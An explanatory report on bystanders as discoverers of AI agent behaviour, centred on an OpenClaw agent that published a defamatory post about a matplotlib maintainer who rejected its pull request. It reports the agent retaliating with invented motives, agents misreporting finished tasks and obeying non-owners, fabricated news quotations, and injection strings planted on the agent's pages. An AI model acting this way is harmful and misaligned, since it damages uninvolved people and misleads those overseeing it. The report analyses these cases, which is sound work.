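# Bystanders as discoverers of AI agent behavior

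## Who are the bystanders of an AI agent, and what do they see that others do not?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop and allows to take actions, such as sending email, running commands on a computer or posting online. People mostly use agents for their own tasks, but the agents' actions often reach other people. Agents propose changes to strangers' software projects, file bug reports, write unsolicited emails, click through websites and occasionally access computer systems without permission. A bystander is a person or organisation that an agent's actions reach, but who neither runs the agent nor asked it for anything.

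Bystanders often find out what an agent has done before anyone responsible for it does. In February 2026, an agent published an attack on a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, after the volunteer rejected its code. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed a break-in four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

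The operator is the person or organisation that starts an agent and can stop it. The developer is the company or group that trained the agent's underlying model. The scaffold is the software around the model, which gives it tools, memory, schedules and standing instructions. One organisation can be both operator and developer, as OpenAI was in the Hugging Face break-in, but for most agents they are different parties who have never spoken. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) uses "owner" and "provider" for roughly the same two roles. Its third term, "non-owner", is broader than "bystander" because it covers anyone without administrative control who deals with the agent, including people who chat with it on purpose.

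### How an agent works

When someone asks a chatbot a question, they read the answer themselves, and a wrong or rude one goes no further unless they copy it somewhere. An agent's output goes to a program that carries it out.

One example is OpenClaw, the scaffold behind much of the agent activity of 2026. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, first published it in November 2025 as Clawdbot and briefly renamed it Moltbot, according to the UN University Campus Computing Centre's *The Lobster in the Machine* (2026). The operator installs the free, open-source software on a home computer or a rented server, picks a model, and connects both to messaging apps, files, a web browser and a command line.

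A turn begins when an incoming message or a timer wakes the agent. OpenClaw combines instructions, notes and the conversation so far into one long text and sends it to the model. The model returns either a reply or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something, such as run a command, open a page or send an email. OpenClaw executes the call, adds the result to the text and sends everything to the model again. This repeats until the model returns a reply with no tool call. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) describes this cycle as the common core of a family of personal agents that became popular in early 2026.

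The model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so any continuity the agent has comes from text files on the operator's machine, which OpenClaw copies into the model's input. AGENTS.md holds operating rules, USER.md describes the operator, and MEMORY.md stores long-term notes. SOUL.md, the persona file, describes who the agent is supposed to be and how it should behave. Shapira and colleagues, who worked with OpenClaw in February 2026, point out that the agent can modify all of these files, including its own operating instructions.

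OpenClaw encourages agents to edit their own persona files. The current *SOUL.md template* ends with the line "This file is yours to evolve". It also includes a request that the agent tell the user about any change, but the agent can edit that request too. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* gives operators a ready-made prompt for having the agent rewrite its persona with strong opinions, less hedging and no corporate-sounding rules. So the text that shapes an agent's conduct on a given day may be text its operator never wrote, and perhaps never read.

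Timers let an agent act while nobody is talking to it. The versions of OpenClaw that people ran in early 2026 had two kinds. A heartbeat prompted the model, every 30 minutes by default, to go through a checklist in a file named HEARTBEAT.md. If nothing needed attention, the model returned a fixed acknowledgement, which OpenClaw discarded. If the file was missing, the heartbeat ran anyway and, according to OpenClaw's documentation, "the model decides what to do". A cron job (named after a Unix scheduling program) ran at a set time and could run in a separate session. Since *v2026.8.1*, both have been called "Automations", and OpenClaw no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md when it runs.

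Agents did little with this freedom in the study that looked most closely. Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks, four on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, with email accounts, a shared chat server and unrestricted access to a command line. Twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to break them. Humans initiated most of what the agents did. The agents very rarely used heartbeats or cron jobs to pursue a goal on their own, and they kept asking for detailed instructions, even one that had orders to act autonomously. Scheduled jobs often failed to fire because of bugs, which may partly explain this, but Shapira and colleagues saw no more initiative after they upgraded the software.

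On the same laboratory's website, Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* says that the agents set up their own email and that "Nobody told them how", but according to the paper the setup took significant human help. The paper is the better guide, since the agents or their collaborators wrote some of the website's text. The website is still useful for the self-introduction of an agent called Mira, according to which Mira began by cold-emailing everyone in the lab before anyone told it to stop.

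An operator can make an agent more active without much programming. *OpenLife* (2026), a project that tries to get OpenClaw agents to persist on their own, removed or inverted several defaults that stood in the way, including a clause against self-preservation and a tendency to stay silent unless addressed. Two agents on the same scaffold can therefore behave very differently when idle because of a few paragraphs of text.

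### How an agent comes to act on strangers

An agent with an email account or a login on a public website can reach anyone who can be contacted that way. The operator orders some of what the agent then does. Other actions follow from a broad standing instruction, such as "find useful things to do in this area", combined with a timer. Still others start with a third party. Several of the agents that Shapira and colleagues tested did what people other than their owners asked, including things the owners would never have approved.

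OpenClaw's defaults are meant to keep agents away from strangers. Its *AGENTS.md* file lists emails, tweets, public posts and anything else that leaves the machine under "Ask first". But the same file lets agents "commit and push your own changes", which means uploading code, without permission. These are plain-language instructions that the model usually follows, but the operator can delete them and a long conversation can bury them. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) also describes a software lock in OpenClaw, an approval manager that holds risky tool calls until a human authorises them. How much this protects strangers depends on how the operator has set it up, and Shapira and colleagues gave the agents in their study no tool restrictions.

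Agents also meet one another. Moltbook, a Reddit-style social network whose posters are agents, registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks, according to Shapira and colleagues. *Into the mist*, an essay that Clark, an Anthropic employee, wrote when the site was new, compares reading it to reading Reddit if most of the posters were aliens pretending to be human.

### GitHub in brief

Many of the known encounters between agents and bystanders took place on GitHub, the website where programmers store and share code. Each project is kept in a repository, a folder of files with the full history of changes to them. Anyone with an account can usually open an issue, a post on the project's public list of bugs and requests. An outsider who wants to change the code edits a copy and opens a pull request, a proposed change that the site displays line by line. Maintainers, the people who decide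 what goes into the project and are often volunteers, then review the pull request and can merge it into the code or close it.

Suppose an operator spends a few seconds asking an agent, in one sentence, to fix bugs in open-source science software. The agent searches open issues, copies a repository, edits the code and runs the tests, none of which affects anybody. Then it opens a pull request, and a volunteer has a new item to read from an account that looks much like any other. The volunteer may need half an hour to work out whether the change is correct.

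### Who can see what

Different parties hold different traces of such an episode. Besides the operator, the developer and the bystander, there is usually a hosting platform, the company whose site or service the agent acts on. In this example, it is GitHub.

| Party | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The transcript (the record of what the agent read, wrote and did), the persona and memory files, the schedules | How the people on the other end took it, unless they complain |
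| Developer | The calls to its own model that pass through its own service: the text that went in and the text that came out | Calls to other developers' models; later effects in the world; anything at all if the model runs on the operator's hardware |
| Hosting platform | What the account does on that platform, and technical details such as login times and network addresses | The instructions behind the activity; what the same agent does elsewhere |
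| Bystander | The message, pull request, post or log entry that reached them, and the account's public history | The transcript, the model, the operator's identity, whether a human gave the order |

The operator can in principle see far more of an agent's behavior than anyone else, but may not read the full record. According to OpenClaw's *Session state on disk*, the scaffold keeps the conversation and the tool calls in a database on the machine that runs it. The ordinary chat window hides heartbeat prompts and routine acknowledgements, though the transcript can still contain them. Relying on the agent's own summaries is worse still, because Shapira and colleagues found several cases in which agents reported a task as finished while the state of the computer contradicted the report.

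A developer that serves its model over the internet receives a good deal of what the agent is working from, often including the persona file, because the scaffold sends the instructions, notes and results with each call. In that sense it can see more than a bystander can, but its view is still partial. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and others among those an OpenClaw agent can use, and OpenClaw also lets the operator assign a separate, cheaper model to heartbeats. If an agent answers its operator with one company's model and runs its half-hourly heartbeats on another's, neither company sees everything the agent does. Each call also arrives among an enormous number of others, with nothing attached to show that a stranger later objected to the result.

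Bystanders have the least complete record of what an agent did, but they know things the other parties do not. A maintainer can tell that a confident bug report describes a bug that does not exist. A person accused by an agent knows whether the accusation is true, while a false accusation can read as fluently as a true one in the transcript.

### Why the bystander often notices first

The operator is usually absent, because agents run around the clock and the point of having one is to stop paying attention to the task. OpenClaw's scheduling page, *Automations*, lists three places a job's output can go: a chat channel, a webhook (an automatic message to another program) or nowhere. In the documentation from before the August release, heartbeats by default sent nothing to the operator's messaging apps. Such settings change from release to release, so one cannot assume that any particular agent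 in February was running silently. Still, operators often say nothing because they do not know what their agent has done. In one case Shapira and colleagues describe, an agent wrecked its owner's email setup at someone else's request, and the owner did not know.

The developer would have to go looking, with some idea of what to look for. A call in which the model writes a blog post about a programmer resembles the many other calls in which models write blog posts. Automated filters can catch requests for malware or stolen passwords, but they have little to detect in a post that is unfair to one person.

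An operator's accounts show what an agent costs to run, but not the volunteer's lost half hour or the damage to somebody's reputation, so they give the operator no sign that anything is wrong. OpenClaw's advice on the cost of heartbeats, for example, concerns tokens, the units of text for which model providers bill, and recommends ways to cut a single run from around 100,000 tokens to a few thousand. The people harmed have every reason to find out where the harm came from.

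A bystander who notices what an agent is doing can close a pull request or block an account, but only the operator, the developer or the platform can stop the agent. The discovery delay is the time between an agent's act and the moment when someone able to stop the agent learns of it. A bystander who notices within minutes shortens this delay only if the news reaches someone who can stop the agent.

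### When the bystander notices nothing

Bystanders often don't know that an agent has affected them. If a pull request is good and the account looks human, a maintainer merges it and never learns that an agent wrote it. If an agent reads a website through an ordinary browser, the visit looks like any other in the owner's logs. An intruding agent that logs in with a valid password and copies files without changing them may leave no traces that anyone would think to check.

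In other cases the harm happens out of the bystander's sight. Agents in the study by Shapira and colleagues disclosed sensitive information to people who had no right to it. When such information concerns a third person, nothing notifies that person. In one case, agents also passed libellous claims among themselves. If only agents and their owners read the channel, the subject of those claims would hear of them by accident, if at all.

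An agent's behavior can also be harder to notice when it is spread across many people who don't know each other. Mira's emails went to members of one laboratory, who could compare them, and somebody told the agent to stop. Had the same emails gone to a thousand unrelated people, each would have seen one slightly too enthusiastic introduction from an unknown address, and most would have deleted it.

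## What happened when an agent published an attack on the maintainer who rejected its code?

Scott Shambaugh, an engineer in Denver, is one of the volunteers who maintain Matplotlib, which gets about 130 million downloads a month. He described the agent's attack on him in a series of four blog posts, all under the title *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026). Most of what is known about the case comes from those posts, the public record on GitHub and the agent's own blog.

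By early 2026 the project was getting a surge of low-quality code written with coding agents, more than the maintainers could comfortably review. They adopted a rule that any new code needs a human in the loop who can show that they understand the change. At first, according to Shambaugh, the problem was people pasting in chatbot output. Once OpenClaw and Moltbook became popular, agents began to appear that seemed to have no person directing them.

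### The pull request

A GitHub account called crabby-rathbun opened pull request 31132 on 10 February, according to NDTV's *AI Bot Tries To Publicly Shame Developer After Its Code Gets Rejected*. The account presented itself as MJ Rathbun, a "scientific coding specialist" that aimed to improve open-source research software. One of Shambaugh's readers traced the profile picture to Mary Jane Rathbun, a Smithsonian zoologist who specialised in crustaceans and died in 1943. OpenClaw's users are fond of crab and lobster jokes, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) took the row of crustacean emoji on the profile as a hint that the account was running on OpenClaw.

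The pull request addressed issue 31130, in which Shambaugh had proposed a small speed improvement. Parts of matplotlib joined separate lists of numbers into one table using a function that interleaved them one number at a time, which is slow. The alternative copies each list in one go and then reads the table sideways, which moves no data. The two methods give the same result only if the lists have matching dimensions, so somebody has to check each place in the code before making the swap. The agent said it wrote a script for this check, found three places where the swap was safe, and cut the time for the operation from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds, or about 36 percent.

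In his second post, Shambaugh explains that he spent more time writing up the issue, describing the solution and running the benchmarks than he would have spent making the change himself. He did so because the issue carried the label "Good first issue", which projects use for easy tasks that let newcomers learn how contributing works, with a maintainer's help. He regards that effort as wasted on an agent.

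The maintainer closed the pull request, a step he describes as routine. His closing comment cited the agent's own website, as Mossdorf reports in *WTF* for the German technology site heise, and said the issue was for human contributors. Reports differ by a day on when this happened, probably in part because Tuesday night in Denver is already Wednesday in Europe.

### The attack

The agent responded on its own blog on 11 February with a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". According to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in MishTalk's *AI Bot Gets Mad at Human for Rejecting its Code*, Shambaugh learned of the post when he woke up early that Wednesday. The agent had tagged him and linked the post in the thread of the closed pull request.

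A second post from the same day, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), lists the agent's steps, including some of the commands. The agent looked up Shambaugh's GitHub profile and searched for the issues and pull requests he had opened in matplotlib. It found at least seven performance improvements of his that the project had accepted. The agent wrote its post around that finding, uploaded the text to GitHub's free web hosting and commented on the pull request with a link. The first link had the wrong format, so the agent deleted the comment and posted it again. Shapira and colleagues found that agents' accounts of their own work are often unreliable, but in this case the post and the comment were public and match the list.

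None of this took any special ability. The agent attacked Shambaugh with the same tools it had used to send him code.

The attack mainly accused Shambaugh of hypocrisy. The agent wrote that he had got his own 25 percent speedup into matplotlib, then rejected its 36 percent speedup because of who had submitted it. It claimed he did this because he was insecure, felt threatened by a machine that could do his job, and was protecting his "little fiefdom". It called the decision prejudice and asked readers whether people like him should decide who gets to contribute. Shambaugh says the agent also searched beyond GitHub for personal information about him and used it to argue that he was "better than this".

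Some of the agent's post was accurate. Shambaugh had closed the pull request without reviewing the code, and he does work on performance. But the agent made up his motives. It stated his insecurity as fact, based only on a short comment and a list of old pull requests, neither of which shows what a person feels. Shambaugh says that it presented other hallucinated details as true as well. The charge of hypocrisy was also unfounded, because Shambaugh had found this improvement himself and deliberately left it for someone else to make. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied a Developer* quotes the passage in which the agent dismisses that explanation as a sudden concern for "human contributors learning".

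The code would not have been merged anyway. When the maintainers discussed the idea further, they decided that the gain was too fragile and too dependent on the particular machine to be worth the trouble. They decided this after Shambaugh had closed the pull request, so it was not the reason he gave at the time, but it weakens the agent's claim that prejudice had kept a good improvement out of matplotlib.

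In *Two Hours of War*, the agent files its post under the heading "Counterattack". The lessons it lists include "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". Its next steps are to monitor whether Shambaugh responds, consider appealing to the other maintainers, and document future incidents to build a case for the rights of AI contributors.

### The apology and the thread

Shambaugh replied in the thread, writing mostly for other agents that might later read it, to explain how people there expect contributors to behave. Ars Technica counted 45 comments in the thread, and NDTV reports that the maintainers locked it after the dispute went viral.

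The agent then apologised in the thread and in another blog post. It promised to do better about reading projects' policies before contributing and to "keep my responses focused on the work, not the people", as Gizmodo quotes it. But the attack stayed online, and the agent kept sending pull requests to other projects.

For his third post, Shambaugh collected the account's GitHub data with the help of a reader, Robert Lehmann, and found that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The agent published the attack eight hours into that period. Shambaugh thinks the agent probably acted without a person steering it during that time, but others, including Gizmodo, doubt this.

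### Shambaugh's reply and the invented quotations

Shambaugh spent hours that same Wednesday drafting a reply so that anyone who looked him up would also find his version. It was online by 12 February. He called the episode an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper", security jargon for software trying to get its code into a widely used product by harming the person blocking it. He thought the attempt had failed with him but would work today on the right person. He gave the example of a future employer asking a chatbot to review his job application, and the chatbot finding the post and reporting that he is a prejudiced hypocrite.

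Shambaugh also linked the case to blackmail, recalling tests at Anthropic in which models threatened to expose an affair to avoid a shutdown. The attack is better described as public shaming, because blackmail needs a threat that the target can avert by complying, and the agent published straight away without offering him a deal. He fears that a later agent will find something truly compromising and withhold it in return for a favour, and he is right that such an agent would research its target in much the same way.

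He ended by asking whoever ran the agent to get in touch, since he had no other way of reaching them. He said they could stay anonymous, and asked which model the agent used and what its persona file contained.

The press quickly took up the story, and one report added more false information. *After a routine code rejection, an AI agent published a hit piece* (Edwards and Orland, 2026), published by Ars Technica, presented words that Shambaugh had never written as quotations from his blog. Nobody at Ars had contacted him. His blog blocks AI programs that collect text from websites, so he guessed that somebody had asked ChatGPT or a similar chatbot for quotations and that it had made up plausible ones when it couldn't open the page. One of the invented quotations was a warning that inaccurate content "can become part of a persistent public record".

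Shambaugh pointed out the error in his second post, a day after the first. By that Friday afternoon Ars had pulled the article, locked the comments and begun an investigation, according to a staff member's forum post that one of Shambaugh's readers copied out. Ars then admitted in a statement that AI had generated the quotations, and its senior AI reporter apologised and took responsibility. Here again, the person affected caught the error. Shambaugh knew he hadn't written the quotations, which were plausible enough to get past the newsroom.

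When Ars retracted the story, it told readers that the story had not met its standards but did not give the specific reason. Shambaugh found that some people concluded the agent's attack had never happened, and he asked Ars to restore the original text with an explanation. He still sees the affair as an example of accountability working, because Ars had a reputation to lose and the more than 1,300 people who commented on its statement knew whom to blame. At that point, nobody had come forward to take responsibility for MJ Rathbun.

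Other journalists disagreed about how seriously to take the attack. Elizabeth Spiers, in *Revenge of the Angry Bot*, treated the agent as autonomous by all indications and as a warning about weak guardrails. Gizmodo complained that the Wall Street Journal's article, headlined "When AI Bots Start Bullying Humans, Even Silicon Valley Gets Rattled", could leave readers thinking that the agent was sentient and wanted to hurt people. About half of that article concerned Anthropic's safety work, and Gizmodo noted that frightening stories about AI are good advertising for a company that presents itself as the careful one. The Internet Governance Project's *Did an AI Application Really Bully a Human* (2026) makes a similar charge against AI safety researchers, arguing that they need evidence of dangerous machines to keep their funding and the public's attention. That criticism may be fair for laboratory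 demonstrations, but it hardly applies here, because Shambaugh maintains a charting library and anyone could read the post, the comment and the pull request.

In his third post, Shambaugh also wrote that chatbots he asked to research his case often stopped partway through, which he attributed to safety filters. Two of his readers thought the cause was a string that makes Anthropic's Claude models refuse, which people had been pasting all over the agent's GitHub pages. One of them added that the pages also contained many attempts to hijack any AI that read them. By then, the evidence an outsider could collect included a fair amount of material that other outsiders had planted.

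### The operator's account

About six days after the attack, the operator posted anonymously on the agent's blog. They described MJ Rathbun as a kind of social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. Its main job was to find bugs in science-related projects, fix them and open pull requests.

Shambaugh's fourth post reprints large parts of this account. The agent ran on OpenClaw with its own accounts, in a sandboxed virtual machine, a simulated computer closed off from the operator's own files. This setup protected the operator from the agent, but not the projects it sent code to. The operator thought maintainers could, at worst, close a pull request and block the account.

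Shambaugh and The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* both explain that the operator also switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did. Shambaugh had asked which model wrote the attack, but he learned only that the agent had used several.

On the operator's instructions, the agent set up and managed cron jobs for almost everything. The jobs had it check GitHub for mentions of its name, look for repositories, copy and change code, open pull requests and respond to issues. The check for mentions is probably how the model received the comment Shambaugh left when he closed its pull request, without anyone prompting it.

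The operator had also told the agent to build a website and blog often about its work, because they preferred reading a blog to getting messages. This helps explain the attack. The agent routinely reported to its operator through public posts about the day's events, and on 11 February the main event was a rejected pull request. Before the operator came forward, Gizmodo had found a fill-in-the-blanks template on the blog, with gaps for what the agent had learned that day and why it was interesting, and inferred that somebody was directing it to churn out such posts. The operator's account supports this inference, but only for blogging in general.

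The operator supervised the agent only through replies of five to ten words. They would ask what code it had fixed, or whether there were any blog updates. When the agent brought them a maintainer's comment, they usually answered "you respond, dont ask me", which in effect cancelled OpenClaw's default rule about asking before anything goes public.

The operator wrote that they did not know why the agent had decided to post the attack. As Shambaugh prints the passage, the operator did not instruct the agent to attack his profile, "did tell it what to say or how to respond", and did not review the post before it went up. The middle clause contradicts the other two. A missing "not" is by far the most likely explanation, since the operator elsewhere gives "respond how you want" as a typical instruction, and The Decoder summarises the passage as a plain denial. Read literally, though, the sentence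 is an admission, and nobody has been able to check the anonymous operator's account.

The operator says the agent messaged them about the negative feedback after it had linked its post. By their account, they replied only "you should act more professional". The passage doesn't give the time of this reply, so it is unclear whether it led to the apology. The operator knew about the trouble and could have stopped the agent, but it kept running for six days after the attack. They did not explain why. Shambaugh suspects they were too interested in how the experiment would turn out.

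The operator apologised to Shambaugh "if" the experiment had personally harmed him. In a farewell quoted by The Decoder, the operator told the agent that "we had good intentions, but things just didn't work out". Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and GitHub to keep the account online as a record. By the time he published his fourth post, crabby-rathbun had gone quiet.

### The persona file

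The post included the agent's SOUL.md, which opens by describing the agent as important and not a chatbot, then adds "Your [sic] a scientific programming God!" Under "Core Truths", the file instructs the agent to skip pleasantries, keep answers short, swear when a swear word fits, and be funny. The agent should "have strong opinions", stop hedging, and try to work things out before asking. When it is right, it should not back down or let "humans or AI bully or intimidate" it. It should call things out, with "charm over cruelty", and champion free speech and the First Amendment. Under "The Only Real Rule", the file tells the agent not to be an asshole or leak private material, and allows everything else.

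The closing lines, on memory and on the agent's freedom to edit the file, follow the OpenClaw template. Some of the rest is a more forceful version of the February template, which already included instructions to have opinions and to be resourceful before asking for help. OpenClaw's personality guide has similar advice, so many operators probably had files like this one.

Shambaugh finds it remarkable how ordinary the file is. It describes a character in a page of plain English, and the model played that character. Getting a chatbot to behave badly usually takes a jailbreak, a prompt written to trick the model into ignoring its training. Shambaugh reprints one for comparison, which wraps the forbidden request in formatting rules, odd dividers and a declaration that the model is now free. MJ Rathbun's file has none of these features. He also quotes a blogger, Theahura, who is suspicious of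 the lines about being a god and about free speech but still calls the configuration very tame.

This is right about jailbreaks, but the file is less neutral than that suggests. It instructs the agent to push back against humans who try to intimidate it. The agent's whole job is to submit work for strangers to accept or refuse, so this is fairly direct guidance on how to take a refusal. Shambaugh concludes that the file was "primed for drama". But the file also forbids being an asshole, and the agent wrote the post anyway. Nobody can tell from one episode which lines mattered. That would take running the same model many times with and without them, and outsiders have no model to test because the operator rotated between models.

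The operator did not know who had written the key lines, "Don't stand down" and the one about free speech, when they had entered the file, or whether they had changed since. The operator had connected the agent to Moltbook early on and assumed that the file had changed there. The agent published its own copy in a late post called "My Internals – Before The Lights Go Out". This copy matches the operator's except that it lacks the last several lines, including the invitation to edit the file. The agent wrote of the file's authorship, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me."

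### Who took the agent's side

In his second post, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen online sided with the agent. These comments generally appeared where people had linked directly to the agent's blog, and were less common where readers had started from his own post or the full thread. He concluded that the attack had worked because it was well written and emotionally compelling, and because few people have time to check every claim they read.

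The figure is the maintainer's impression of a discussion in which he was the target, not a count. It is also flawed because some of the commenters were agents. An OpenClaw agent called Ember posted long, sympathetic comments through its human under two of his posts. Other agents may have commented on either side without saying so. The Decoder later repeated the estimate as a quarter of the people who had commented on the controversy, and left out his qualification.

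Some of the agent's defenders had a reasonable point about the code. Matt Mullenweg, a co-founder of the blogging software WordPress, wrote in *Misaligned PRs* that he would probably have accepted the original pull request. He did not defend the attack, which he took as a sign that the strange behavior people had read about was now "breaking containment". He also wondered whether anyone can license AI-written code if nobody can hold copyright in it. A reader of Shambaugh's blog argued that the maintainers could have avoided the row by rejecting the change on its technical merits, and that a human would also have been annoyed to do the work and then hear that nobody wanted the improvement. Another reader replied that a human would at least have learned something from the feedback.

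That criticism is about how to run a project, and one can accept all of it without thinking the attack was justified. Some programmers discussing the case went further and argued that people approve of calling out hypocrisy, and that the agent had done this but misread the situation. This defence has some merit, because the post does read like many that angry human contributors have written over the years. But the agent did more than misread the situation. It had Shambaugh's actual reason in front of it and added a diagnosis of his character.

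The fullest defence of the agent came on 24 February in a personal blog post addressed to it, on the assumption that it might read the post. *I See You, MJ Rathbun* (2026) describes the attack as self-advocacy and as the defence of an identity against an injustice. It argues that Shambaugh rejected technically sound work, a "mathematically verified" 36 percent improvement, because MJ Rathbun was an AI agent. The 36 percent is calculated correctly, but it comes from a speed measurement on one machine, which is not a mathematical proof. The maintainers had dropped the idea because the gain varied between machines.

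The agent later defended itself in a comment on a pull request to its website's repository, which Shambaugh quotes in his third post. It rejected the view that the operator is to blame, arguing that a boss can retrain or fire a human subordinate, whereas an operator can do little with an agent beyond adding a line to its instructions. It also wrote that it had been told to work things out with maintainers and stop wasting tokens on arguments, but only after the matplotlib affair. It attributed both this guidance and its deployment to "MJ (crabby-rathbun)", which is the agent's own name. Shambaugh advised against reading much into such a confused comment. The agent's main argument is wrong, because an operator can switch an agent off.

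## How can an outsider tell whether an agent acted on its own?

An act is autonomous if the operator neither ordered nor approved it, and directed otherwise. MJ Rathbun's operator says they never ordered the attack on Scott Shambaugh, and only the operator has the transcript that could confirm it. Everyone else has to rely on public traces, such as when the account was active, how its posts read and what it did next.

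The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reported, before anyone had come forward, that Shambaugh could not prove whether the agent had acted on its own. After the operator posted their account, Shambaugh estimated the odds of three explanations. He gave 75 percent to the agent acting autonomously, 20 percent to the operator telling it to write the attack or seeing it happen and approving, and 5 percent to there being no agent, only a person who wrote the post or manually prompted a chatbot to write it.

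He divided the 75 percent into two versions without giving separate odds. In one, the operator wrote a combative persona file and the attack was a foreseeable result of negligence. In the other, the file gradually changed as the agent edited it. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between. These are the considered guesses of the person the agent attacked. He doesn't show how he weighed the evidence, but he lists it, so others can check which explanations each item helps to tell apart.

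### Fifty-nine hours without sleep

GitHub records the time of every public action an account takes. If a person runs an account by hand, the record has a gap of several hours on most days while that person sleeps. Crabby-rathbun's record has no such gap in the 59 hours that Shambaugh charted, and the attack came eight hours into that period.

Bayes' rule shows how much this evidence should change the probability of each explanation. It multiplies the probability each explanation had before the evidence by the chance of seeing that evidence if the explanation were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates from any source.

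| Explanation | Before | Chance of 59 hours of regular activity | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | 50% | 80% | 0.400 | 65% |
| Directed agent | 30% | 70% | 0.210 | 34% |
| Human posing as an agent | 20% | 2% | 0.004 | under 1% |

The update nearly rules out a human impostor. An autonomous agent goes from two and a half times as likely as an impostor to a hundred times as likely. The 2 percent may be too low, since a person could write a script or share the work with a friend in another time zone. But even at 10 percent, the probability of an impostor would be about 3 percent.

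The ratio between autonomous and directed rises only slightly, from about 1.7 to 1.9, because an agent on timers runs all night whether or not its operator sent it a message on Tuesday evening. One message would have been enough to direct it. The table gives the directed agent a slightly lower chance of all-night activity only because an operator who steers closely might leave more traces of their own working day.

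Several of Shambaugh's other points also suggest that software did the work but don't show who wanted it done. He notes that the agent did its research and wrote two posts of around a thousand words faster than a person could have done manually, that everything went through GitHub's command-line tool, and that the text is full of the habits of AI writing. The 59 hours had already suggested that software did the work, so these points partly count the same evidence again.

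The hour of publication could be more informative. If the stretch began on Tuesday evening in Denver, the attack was published in the middle of the night or very early in the morning, Denver time. An operator in that part of the world was probably asleep, which suggests that the agent acted on its own, though it could already have had a standing order to retaliate. In Europe it was daytime. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but has kept them private because he does not want to start a witch hunt. That is a good reason, but it means that outsiders cannot use one of the more informative facts in the case.

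Shambaugh also plotted the account's activity by time of day, hoping to learn how it operated. He learned little from it. Much of what the agent did was in response to other people, so he thought the pattern mostly reflected when American users were awake. A better attempt might exclude replies and count only unprompted actions, such as opening a pull request in a new project. He has published the data, so anyone can try this.

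### The smaller clues

Writing style gives only limited help in telling whether an agent acted on its own. The agent's posts have em-dashes, bold text, short lead-in questions and headings throughout, and the same solemn tone on every topic. The operator's post has spelling mistakes and wanders. The operator is therefore unlikely to have typed the attack word by word. But a person pasting a chatbot's answer into the blog would produce the same style, as would an agent following orders. One of Shambaugh's readers also noticed that another agent had offered to correct a typo on MJ Rathbun's website, and took the typo as a hint that a person had helped write some of the text.

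The operator's post uses curly apostrophes, which word processors insert automatically, while the agent's posts use the plain kind found on a keyboard. Shambaugh infers that somebody wrote the operator's post in a word processor and copied it over. This supports the claim that a person wrote the confession, which an agent could also have written, but it is not evidence of what that person told the agent a week earlier.

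The same test flags a paragraph in the persona file. In the copy that Shambaugh reprints, nearly all the apostrophes are plain, but the paragraph beginning "Don't stand down" has curly ones. It is one of the passages whose origin the operator could not explain, and it probably came from a different source than the lines around it. The operator may have pasted it from a phone or word processor, or the agent may have copied it from a web page.

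Other evidence about the file is also mixed. "Your a scientific programming God!" and the misspelled "ammendment" look like a person's typing, while many other lines look like a model's. The file included an instruction for the agent to inform its user of any change, but the operator says they don't know when the key lines appeared. Either the agent ignored that instruction, the operator ignored the agent, or there was no change to report. Shambaugh treats the close match between the agent's copy of the file and the operator's as evidence that the file is real. But the operator could post to the agent's blog, so the two copies are not independent evidence.

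People have read the agent's apology in opposite ways. Shambaugh thinks an apology followed by no further attacks does not fit somebody who was trolling. Financial Express' *It got rejected. Then it wrote a hit piece* took the same apology to mean that someone was monitoring the agent. Neither reading is strong, because the apology has a more ordinary explanation. The agent had a job that checked for mentions of its name, and many people in the thread were telling it that it had behaved badly. A model that receives a lot of criticism often apologises without being told to.

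Shambaugh also argues that an operator who was present would have taken the attack down after the apology. But by their own account, the operator knew about the negative feedback and left the post online anyway. This weakens the argument, since someone who had ordered the attack might have left it up too.

The operator took six days to come forward. Shambaugh lists the delay as evidence that the agent was directed, since a person horrified by an accident would presumably have spoken sooner, and lists the operator's coming forward at all as evidence that it acted autonomously. Fear would explain the delay about as well as guilt. By then many angry people wanted to know who ran the agent, and an operator who had merely been careless had good reason to hide.

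One or two hours after the story took off on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, somebody created a cryptocurrency called RATHBUN. A person who planned to sell such a coin at its peak would have had a motive to stage the attack. Shambaugh thinks it was more likely created by opportunists with no connection to the agent. A coin inspired by Moltbook had risen 1,800 percent a few weeks earlier, so strangers would probably have launched a RATHBUN coin whether or not the attack was staged. Its existence is therefore weak evidence of staging.

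The gap between 75 and 20 percent has less support than the length of Shambaugh's list suggests. It depends mainly on the operator's word, the lack of a second attack, and a general judgment that a person who answers their agent in five to ten words would not have bothered to order a thousand-word post about a stranger. That judgment seems reasonable, but someone who gives it less weight could consider the two explanations much closer in probability without ignoring any of the evidence.

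### The sceptics

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) linked to the story with little comment in *Malicious AI*, and his readers questioned whether the agent had acted on its own. Daniel Feenberg wrote that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt, and that an AI can no more bear responsibility than a typewriter can. ResearcherZero described a man using prompts to produce the bad code, the rant, and finally the persona file that was supposed to explain the rant. Clive Robinson doubted that any current agent would do this without some prompting, and said something about the story felt wrong, though he could not say what.

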